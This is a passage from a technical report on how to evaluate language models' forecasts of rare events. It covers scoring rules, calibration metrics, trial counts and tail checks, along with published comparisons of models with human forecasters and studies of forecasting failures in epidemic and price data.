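*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows how to build a score that favours caution. The score weights errors by the probability raised to the power −α, so errors at probabilities near zero count for more. The Brier score corresponds to α = 0 and the logarithmic score, for small probabilities, to roughly α = 1. Underestimates are penalised more than equally large overestimates only when α is above 1.5. At α = 2, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is almost five times that for a tenfold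 overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also adjust the formula so that a forecast of zero gets a large but finite penalty. Their method of averaging over many events requires the true probabilities, which researchers can work out for some small language models but not for accidents at a fuel depot.

The Brier score handles forecasts of zero particularly badly. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast above 2 in 1,000, as Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this reason enough to stop using the score, because a forecast of zero is a failure but scores better than 1 in 400, which is a reasonable attempt. Serafini and colleagues are less critical, noting that the score is still proper, but they suggest using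 the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

### Perfect calibration without any skill

Adviser A, who gave all 100 tank gauges the same 10% chance of sticking, was perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which to inspect. A forecaster can even be better calibrated than a more useful one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do.

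The ECE is zero for the first forecaster and about 0.01 for the second, but both proper scores correctly rank the second as better. Its Brier score is 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the first, and its logarithmic score is 0.032, compared with 0.056.

The second forecaster is poorly calibrated partly because there is only one conclave to judge by. This forecaster gave the five front-runners a combined chance of 50%, which would look well calibrated over many conclaves if a front-runner won half of them. But the first forecaster would remain perfectly calibrated over any number of conclaves.

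It therefore helps to report calibration and discrimination separately. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, do this by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Refinement measures how far the frequencies in different bins lie from the overall base rate, so it reflects discrimination. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and is the same for every forecaster. For the three advisers in the tank-gauge example, the parts are:

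| Adviser | Calibration error | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always the base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B (calibrated, discriminates) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| C (discriminates, far too high) | 0.2305 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.298 |

Uncertainty is also the most a forecaster can improve their Brier score by if they start from predicting the base rate, and it shrinks as events get rarer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only predicts the base rate on the 50% questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who only predicts the base rate on the rare events but improves their Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, and appears better.

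If half of a benchmark's questions had a base rate of 1 in 1,000, perfect foresight on that half would improve the average Brier score by only 0.0005 over always forecasting the base rate. That is far too little to notice in practice. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, which had 1,499 questions, the 95% interval for the best model's Brier score ran from 0.123 to 0.146. They also did not design the test to measure skill on rare events, since they wanted questions whose base rates were not extreme. A good average on such a benchmark is therefore hardly any evidence of how well a model forecasts 1-in-1,000 risks.

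### Why ten equal bins can't separate 1% from 0.01%

With ten equal-width bins, every forecast from 0% to 10% goes into the first bin. Suppose 10,000 tanks each have a 1% chance of failing, another 10,000 each have a 0.01% chance, and a model swaps the two probabilities. It predicts 1 failure in the riskier group and 100 in the safer group. About 101 tanks fail, which matches the model's predicted total, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is about zero. Anyone who used its forecasts to decide which tanks to inspect would inspect the wrong ones.

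Even when errors don't cancel out, they produce a small ECE if the events are rare. A model that assigns 1% to every event with a true probability of 0.01% overestimates the risk by a factor of 100. Its ECE is just under 0.01, or one percentage point, which most readers would take for excellent calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on the scale of the probabilities among several faults of ECE.

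Bins that each cover a factor of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%, would reveal both errors if each had enough forecasts. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) notes that more bins expose local errors but make each estimate noisier, especially for rare conditions.

Splitting results by rarity can also reveal differences in calibration that a single average would hide. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tests models on rare diseases and reports that the largest model's ECE was 0.42 on the less rare diseases and 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Those figures concern the model's confidence in its own answers, not the chance of an accident.

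### How many trials does it take?

Better bins don't help if there are too few events to put in them. Suppose a system has run n times without failing, and the trials are independent. If the probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

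For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 trials without a failure. A system would need a true rate of 1 in 100,000 to have about a three-in-four chance of passing.

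Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, because one that occurred but was not recorded also counts as zero.

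At a fuel depot, 30,000 trials could mean observing 1,000 tanks for 30 years each. But the trials would have to be independent, and tanks with the same model of gauge may share a fault.

Comparing two forecasters also takes a lot of data. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 over 10,000 cases. When the higher forecast was true, the logarithmic score failed to distinguish them 70% of the time, and the Brier score failed 79% of the time. When the lower forecast was true, both scores failed about 85% of the time. Researchers can do this calculation before they collect data to find out whether a planned test could detect the error they are worried about.

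Errors in recorded outcomes also make calibration on rare events harder to measure. A human expert checked 100 outcomes that AI agents had recorded for Bosse and colleagues and found 4 errors, including one event that hadn't happened. At one false event per 100 records, the records for 10,000 forecasts of 1-in-1,000 events would contain about 10 real events and 100 false ones.

The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to wrongly recorded outcomes, because a single event recorded by mistake can add a huge penalty. Paleka and colleagues analyse a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share of outcomes is wrong. By their formula, if 5% are wrong, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would score better by never forecasting below about 9%. A test with that many errors would penalise a model for correctly forecasting a probability of 1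 in 1,000.

### Tail calibration

Statisticians have a separate test for extreme values of amounts, such as the size of a spill. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) choose a high threshold and check how often outcomes exceed it and by how much.

The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above the threshold divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. If 1,000 forecasts each give a 1% chance of a spill over 100,000 litres, the expected number of such spills is 10. If 20 happen, the ratio is 2, and the forecast probabilities were half what they should have been.

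The severity check uses only the outcomes above the threshold. For each one, the analyst takes the probability that the forecast placed above the threshold and calculates what share of it lay below the actual amount. If the forecasts are calibrated, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecasts implied that half of the large spills would stay under 150,000 litres, but 18 of the 20 exceeded that. Most of the shares would then be above 0.5, so the forecast tail was too light.

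A forecast is tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises towards the extreme, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity values become evenly spread. Both conditions are necessary because a forecaster who halves the probability of every large spill can still describe the spills' relative sizes perfectly, and so meet only the second condition.

A forecast can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extreme events. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected the raw forecasts in two ways, using either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows for heavier tails. Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall. For heavy rain, the logistic version was badly miscalibrated and the generalised extreme value version was not, even though the logistic version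 had a slightly better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of overall forecast quality.

A forecast with the wrong tail can't be reliably detected from its average score, whichever score is used, because outcomes in the far tail are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the average. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper scoring rule, some forecasts with the wrong tail have expected scores arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

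The tail check also needs data. The highest rainfall threshold was 15 millimetres, which about 1 in 200 observations exceeded. A 1-in-10,000 threshold would have left about eight observations above it. Some studies use "tail" much more loosely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) checks time-series models at the 10% and 90% quantiles, and recommends that future work test the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles.

### Why scoring only the disasters rewards alarmists

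Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards those who overstate risk. Suppose 1,000 tanks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of overflowing, and one does. A careful forecaster gave every tank a 0.1% chance, and an alarmist gave every tank a 90% chance. On the tank that overflowed, the alarmist's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.998. Over all 1,000 tanks, the alarmist scores 0.81 and the careful forecaster scores 0.001.

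Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew the true distribution of each outcome, while an "extremist" used the same distributions shifted upwards by 2.5 units. The informed forecaster had a better CRPS over all outcomes, 0.46 against 2.05. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, 0.79 against 0.96.

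The dilemma can have serious consequences for forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the days before the earthquake, the probability of a strong one in the area was about 1 in 1,000. We can't tell from a single earthquake whether that estimate was too low.

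One solution is to weight thresholds instead of selecting outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each threshold z by a weight, which can be 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it. Cases without an extreme event still count, so every false warning worsens a forecaster's score. With this score, the informed forecaster in the simulation beat the extremist by 0.018 to 0.575. The weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't make up for missing data. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones.

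The choice of questions can cause the same problem in tests of language models. Many researchers test models on past events, and some write the questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found one such question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer was yes, but any sensible forecaster would have given it a tiny probability. The researchers estimate subjectively that over 90% of the questions in the same dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. A model that has learned to answer yes to oddly specific questions would score well on that dataset.

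Search results can also give a model information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. A model asked to forecast a pandemic using those results would have a hint that nobody had at the time. The safest test is to record forecasts before the outcomes are known, but for rare events that may mean waiting many years.

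### A checklist for claims about rare events

Anyone who reads that a model is calibrated on rare events can ask:

- How low did the tested probabilities go? Good calibration between 10% and 90% is not evidence about 1 in 1,000.
- How many events did the low forecasts imply, and how many happened? With about ten expected events, a test will often miss a threefold error.
- Did the researchers group low forecasts by factors of ten, or put everything under 10% in one bin?
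- On questions with low base rates, does the model beat a forecaster who always states the base rate? The comparison should include the logarithmic score.
- Did the researchers choose the questions before the outcomes were known, and did they score the quiet cases too?
- Is the error rate in the recorded outcomes well below the rate of the events themselves?
- If the forecasts are of amounts, did anyone check both how often outcomes passed a high threshold and how far beyond it they went?

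## How accurate are models' forecasts of unlikely events?

The best forecasting systems built on language models are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on yes-or-no questions about world events. Most of the evidence comes from contests on topics such as elections, share prices and company announcements. Few published results separate forecasts of 1% from forecasts of 9%, so the evidence is weak on the first item of the checklist above, how low the tested probabilities went.

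### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from templates applied to public data and ask, for example, whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

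In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which searches for current information and combines several models, was the closest match. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The data are therefore compatible with either equal accuracy or a modest difference.

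The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they and the newer systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty and acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The human sample is also small. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis published under a pseudonym, Dominus (2026) counted only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters.

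Dominus also examined how seeing the market's price affects forecasts. For each market question, the organisers show participants the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 scored significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models did little better than always forecasting 50% when they couldn't see the price. They did far better when they could see it, but still worse than if they had copied it.

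No market sets a price on the chance that a particular tank at a fuel depot will overflow, so a forecasting system that relies on market prices would lose its best source of information there. Newer models seem to rely less on market prices. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. The models could search material from before that date, but not the known prediction-market sites. On the 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, a prediction market, six of the eight models scored close to the market, and the best three scored slightly above it.

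Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest called FutureEval in which people and bots answer the same new questions, so the human forecasts are never out of date. The bots can't see the human answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten of the platform's professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots.

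The Pros won by an average of 1.25 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they won the summer season by 0.26 points, which is statistically a tie. The four best individuals were still all human. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens recent tournament successes to exhibition matches but accepts that AI systems are now close.

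The scoring formula shows how little a tie can reveal about rare events. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, sets out the formula for Metaculus's peer score. With only two teams, it becomes:

Bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened)

If the Pros give an event 1% and the bots give it 0.1%, the bots gain 0.9 points if it doesn't happen and lose 230 if it does. Spread over 99 questions, that loss is 2.3 points per question, which is more than the whole gap in spring. One surprise could therefore decide a season. In a season without one, the bots would gain slightly from their lower forecast even if it was ten times too low.

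### What the questions leave out

Contest questions must resolve soon enough to score, and all those in the spring FutureEval season resolved by May 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that such short horizons limit what the contest can show, but the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in that conclusion. ForecastBench includes some questions about dates years ahead, but it can score them only once those dates have passed.

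FutureEval's 17 categories include pandemics and nuclear risks, but with 297 questions in a season, each category gets few. Organisers also have little reason to ask about a 1-in-10,000 event, because the answer would almost always be no and would hardly help them rank the contestants.

Nearly all the questions concern public events with public evidence. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks, found none that tested bots on an organisation's internal questions with its internal documents. Metaculus suspects that bots could be notably worse at such questions, since models learn mostly from public data. Much of the useful evidence at Buncefield was internal.

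### Results for forecasts below 10%

A risk manager would want to know how many events a model had rated below 10%, below 5% and below 1%, and how many in each group happened. These counts are hard to find. The headline results of ForecastBench and FutureEval are average scores, which can hide large errors on rare events.

In 2025, Janna Lu found that models were fairly well calibrated below 10% but overconfident at high probabilities. The models tested are now well behind the best, and the range below 10% includes both 1 in 11 and 1 in a million, so good calibration across the whole range may not hold for the rarest events.

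Newer calibration figures are no more fine-grained. Wang and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate. With 287 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of similar accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra may be very well calibrated overall. But with bins this wide, ECE is almost useless for judging forecasts of 1% or 0.01%.

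*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a much larger set of 3,000 Polymarket questions and gave the models only the question. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. A base-rate score of 0.216 implies that the less common answer came up about 32% of the time, so the models' average scores mostly reflect events that were not rare. The newest of the four models was Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The models would probably have done better with a search tool.

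Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. The average entry's Brier score relative to the market's was 0.035 worse on these questions than on the most uncertain ones. For the strongest entries, it was 0.013 worse.

Some of that gap is unavoidable. If the market's 2% estimate is correct, no forecaster can expect to beat it, and one who estimates 20% will score 0.032 worse on average. Still, the pattern does not support the idea that models are especially good at forecasting unlikely events.

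The same data could support a more useful test. ForecastBench has over 3,000 resolved market questions, so roughly 1,500 were nearly settled. If the unlikely answer to each had a 1% chance, it should have proved correct in about 15 of them. That is enough to detect a large error in forecasts of 1%, provided the questions are reasonably independent. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be 0.15, which is too few to learn much from.

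Market prices are also an imperfect standard for small probabilities. Economists have long found that bettors overpay for long shots, so unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) looked for this bias in 178 Polymarket contracts. Prices at or below 55% implied 60 events, and 50 happened, but in the lowest of the ten price bins, events happened more often than prices implied. Each bin held only 2 to 50 contracts, too few to establish whether the bias was present. A model that copies market prices would also copy any such bias.

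### Why models misjudge small probabilities

One cause is that models can treat the amount of news about an event as evidence that it will happen. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved yes. The model's average forecast was 20% when no news articles were available to it and 46% when three to five were.

Events that attract coverage may be more likely, which could justify part of that rise. But when Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles to each question, the average forecast still rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the setup. Deliberately false articles moved forecasts much more. Even without added articles, every setup scored worse than a constant forecast of 15%.

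These were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from families released in 2024. Searching improved the accuracy of all eight stronger models that Wang and colleagues tested, and the calibration of seven. The basic problem could still affect estimates of industrial risk, because accident reports describe the years in which something went wrong. A model that reads ten reports of tank overfills before estimating the chance of another learns nothing from them about the years without one.

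Lu and Zhang found two partial remedies. Combining a prompt that stressed base rates with a stricter article filter halved the upward bias. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

A model can also reach a sound conclusion and then give it too low a probability. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes a question about whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated turnout at 1.34 million by multiplying the 1.1 million votes in the primary by 1.22, the usual ratio of general-election to primary turnout. It then treated the ratio as unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In two other cases, the agent identified how a diplomatic event later came about but gave it a probability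 of only 8% or 10%.

Schwarz suggests that training models to avoid overconfidence may have caused this. The cases come from an audit of the agent's 130 worst forecasts, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Some events correctly given an 8% chance will also happen. The New York case is more convincing than the others because the stated probability contradicts the agent's own arithmetic. A user can check for that kind of contradiction before the outcome is known.

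Forecasting contests can also discourage extreme probabilities. Metaculus found that 38% of the winning bot makers in autumn 2025 set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and that the winners who did so tended to score higher. This is probably because a single very confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. These limits make sense in a contest, but a bot with a minimum of 1% can't distinguish a 1-in-1,000 hazard from a 1-in-10,000 one. Anyone who adapts a successful forecasting bot for risk work should check whether it has such a minimum.

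### Word order and the effects of training

Reading a probability from a model's next-word scores, instead of asking the model for a number, brings other errors. In Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), researchers described a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and asked models to complete a sentence about the colour someone drew. GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on red. GPT-4o-mini often changed its behaviour completely when the researchers swapped the order of "white" and "purple" in the sentence.

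None of the six models in the original experiment was better calibrated than random probabilities. In a later retest, GPT-5.2 always chose the more numerous colour and GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the first one listed. GPT-5.2 could only be tested with its reasoning switched off, because OpenAI doesn't provide next-word probabilities otherwise. With reasoning on, it might well have worked out the right answer. Choosing the larger number would be particularly misleading for rare hazards, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on the more common colour would give much the same probabilities for 1 red marble among 100 as for 1 among 10,000.

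The Kensho researchers report that much of this collapse towards one answer appears after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This is evidence that later training can damage the calibration of next-word probabilities, but it doesn't show that the same training makes the numbers a model writes in its answers less accurate.

Training can also improve forecasts if it rewards accuracy. Metaculus cites Foresight-32B, a fairly small model trained on past forecasting questions. On Metaculus questions outside its training set, its Brier score was 0.179, better than the 0.211 of a much larger model without that training. The choice of reward matters for unlikely events, though, because the Brier score rewards a model very little for distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

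### Correcting forecasts after the fact

The usual statistical repair is Platt scaling. It converts a forecast p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), adjusts them with two numbers fitted to past outcomes, and converts the result back into a probability:

New log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Platt scaling corrects overconfidence by moving forecasts towards 50% when its scaling factor, a, is below 1, and corrects excessive caution by moving them towards 0% or 100% when a is above 1. Metaculus found that this method improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

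A correction that is mild for ordinary forecasts can be drastic for small ones. These are the results of two possible corrections, with b set to zero:

| Original forecast | With a = 0.8 | With a = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 25% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.013% |

Either correction moves a 30% forecast by 4 or 5 percentage points, but the first multiplies a 0.1% forecast by four and the second divides it by almost eight. If most of the past questions had forecasts between 10% and 90%, the data would not show whether either correction was right at 0.1%.

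Murphy's version, hierarchical Platt scaling, adds a separate offset to the log-odds for each source of questions, such as stock prices or conflict data, and keeps the offsets small unless the data support larger ones. This prevents the correction from pulling well-founded extreme forecasts towards the middle when events from one source are much rarer than those from the others.

Recalibration made little difference to Murphy's full forecasting agent, which searches for evidence and keeps a running summary of its beliefs. It did help a bare model that had received market prices and base rates but couldn't search. On questions from data series, ordinary Platt scaling improved that model's Brier score only from 0.231 to 0.228, while the hierarchical version improved it to 0.186. Yet the same model had scored a better 0.162 without the prices and base rates. The base rates were too general for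 the particular questions, and recalibration recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Any such method needs outcomes from the kind of event in question, so a depot could fit an offset for sticking gauges but not for explosions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a calibrator that learns from people's forecasts, which are available before the outcomes are known. However, these forecasts come from prediction platforms and may cover politics and economics more than other subjects. The calibrator would also learn any errors people make about small probabilities.

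### A test on armed conflict

A test of conflict forecasts comes closer to the problem of warning about rare dangers. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B whether armed conflict would escalate in 22 countries, meaning that deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. The most striking results came from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which receive heavy news coverage per violent event and together had 5 escalations in 120 cases, a base rate of about 4%.

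For comparison, Nemkova used a rule that predicted escalation if deaths were already rising and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 11 measures of recent violence. The reported rates imply these counts for the four countries:

| Forecaster | Information | Escalations caught, out of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Also three months of event counts | 3 | 24 |
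| Llama 3.3 70B | Country and dates | 2 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Also three months of event counts | 3 | 32 |
| Simple rule | Recent deaths | 3 | 18 |
| Regression | 11 measures of recent violence | 5 | 17 |

GPT-4o predicted no escalation in each of the 120 cases. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little news coverage, and was right in 53. Nemkova concludes that the models were classifying countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting changes.

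That is a plausible reading of Llama's answers, but the evidence against GPT-4o is weaker than it looks because the models had to answer yes or no. If GPT-4o had estimated a perfectly calibrated 4% chance of escalation in every case, it would still naturally have answered "no" each time and been right in 115 of 120 cases. The regression, by contrast, gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, which made it more likely to predict escalation. Asking the models for probabilities would have made the comparison fairer.

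The regression also had better information. In the first test, GPT-4o had no information about recent violence beyond its training data. In the second, it received event counts for the three months before the regression's 30-day window, but no death counts. The event counts improved its results in the four heavily covered countries and worsened them in the others. Across all 22 countries, its F1 score, the measure used for the SAFARI results, fell from 0.333 to 0.168, compared with 0.402 for the regression.

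Five events are also very few. A method that catches only 55% of escalations in the long run would catch all five about 5% of the time. Both language models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show how well today's models would do, and Nemkova leaves open whether newer reasoning models would do better. The result is still a good reason to compare any model with a simple statistical method on the same data.

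### What parity with superforecasters means for rare disasters

Parity with skilled forecasters means that models can now do much of the same work, such as finding a base rate, reading the news and weighing conflicting evidence on an unfamiliar public question. That could already help with parts of a risk assessment, such as estimating the chance of a strike at a supplier or a change in regulations next year. Events like these are common enough for an organisation to check how accurate the forecasts are.

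ForecastBench measured neither models nor superforecasters at probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000. Even if all 57 of the superforecasters' resolved market questions had concerned events with a 1% chance, the expected number of events would have been only about 0.6. Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate the risk of rare disasters, even though that also requires base rates and careful reasoning.

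Some habits that work in forecasting contests could do harm in high-stakes systems. In its standard prompt, Metaculus reminds its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly. That is good advice for most news questions, but at Buncefield an unchanging reading was the sign that something had gone wrong.

An organisation can get some relevant evidence by testing a model on the organisation's own frequent, minor failures. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about one day in seven. A depot with a similar record could ask a model each morning for the chance that the gauge would stick that day, and could score the forecasts meaningfully within months. A good score would show that the model could use the depot's records. The depot would still need a separate estimate of the chance that a stuck gauge would lead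 to an explosion, and it would have no comparable record to check that estimate against.

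## What happens when models forecast extreme values?

Risk managers often need to know how large something will be, such as how many people an epidemic will infect or how far house prices could fall, but most forecasting contests test predictions of whether something will happen. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts when a quantity grew faster than linearly and could suddenly reverse.

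### How the study compared models

Each model forecast a quantity by giving its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 2,000 cases, for example, means a 10% chance of more than 2,000. The researchers joined the five points with straight lines to make a distribution and scored it with CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every threshold.

The researchers measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard AI benchmarks into one number. The 29 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo (114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (155). For each test, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, measured by average CRPS. The correlation is positive if more capable models tended to be more accurate and negative if they tended to be less accurate. It doesn't measure how much worse one model was than another.

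### From a strategy game to epidemics

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) began with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. They say the advantage of a simulated world is that researchers can generate as many large shocks as they need. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast six quantities at intervals up to turn 270. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 at turn 90 to −0.42 at turn 270.

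The reversal came from quantities that could collapse. The treasury ended more than 40% below its peak in 91% of games, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of them. All four had negative correlations at turn 270, although only the treasury's was statistically significant on its own. The correlations were positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score.

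To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model in which new infections depend on the numbers of infected and susceptible people. Cases grew roughly exponentially at first. Between day 70 and day 149, a public health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models received the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

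In a control test, the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar crash. The correlation was +0.61 when the numbers then recovered and +0.70 when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone did not make the more capable models worse. The study did not test exponential growth that continues without a break, where a high forecast would have been right.

Models from different companies differ in both size and training, so the researchers also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. These were the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models continued each series of numbers ten times instead of giving percentiles. The table shows the average CRPS at 210 days, leaving out the most extreme series at both ends.

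| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics | Linear growth, no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, after post-training | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, before post-training | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, after post-training | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Post-training and larger model size each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and combining them made the forecasts worse still. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The worst forecasts were impossible because they exceeded the largest simulated population, 1 million people. Anyone who knew that the numbers were infections could have prevented these errors by capping the forecasts at the size of the population.

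### Results on real data

The pattern also appeared in real data, again with no labels on the numbers.

| Data | Series | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices after December 2005 | 19 metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
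| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The researchers chose the first three datasets because they already knew that growth had reversed. A forecaster who always predicted a reversal would do well on these datasets, much as one who always predicted disaster would do well if only disasters were scored.

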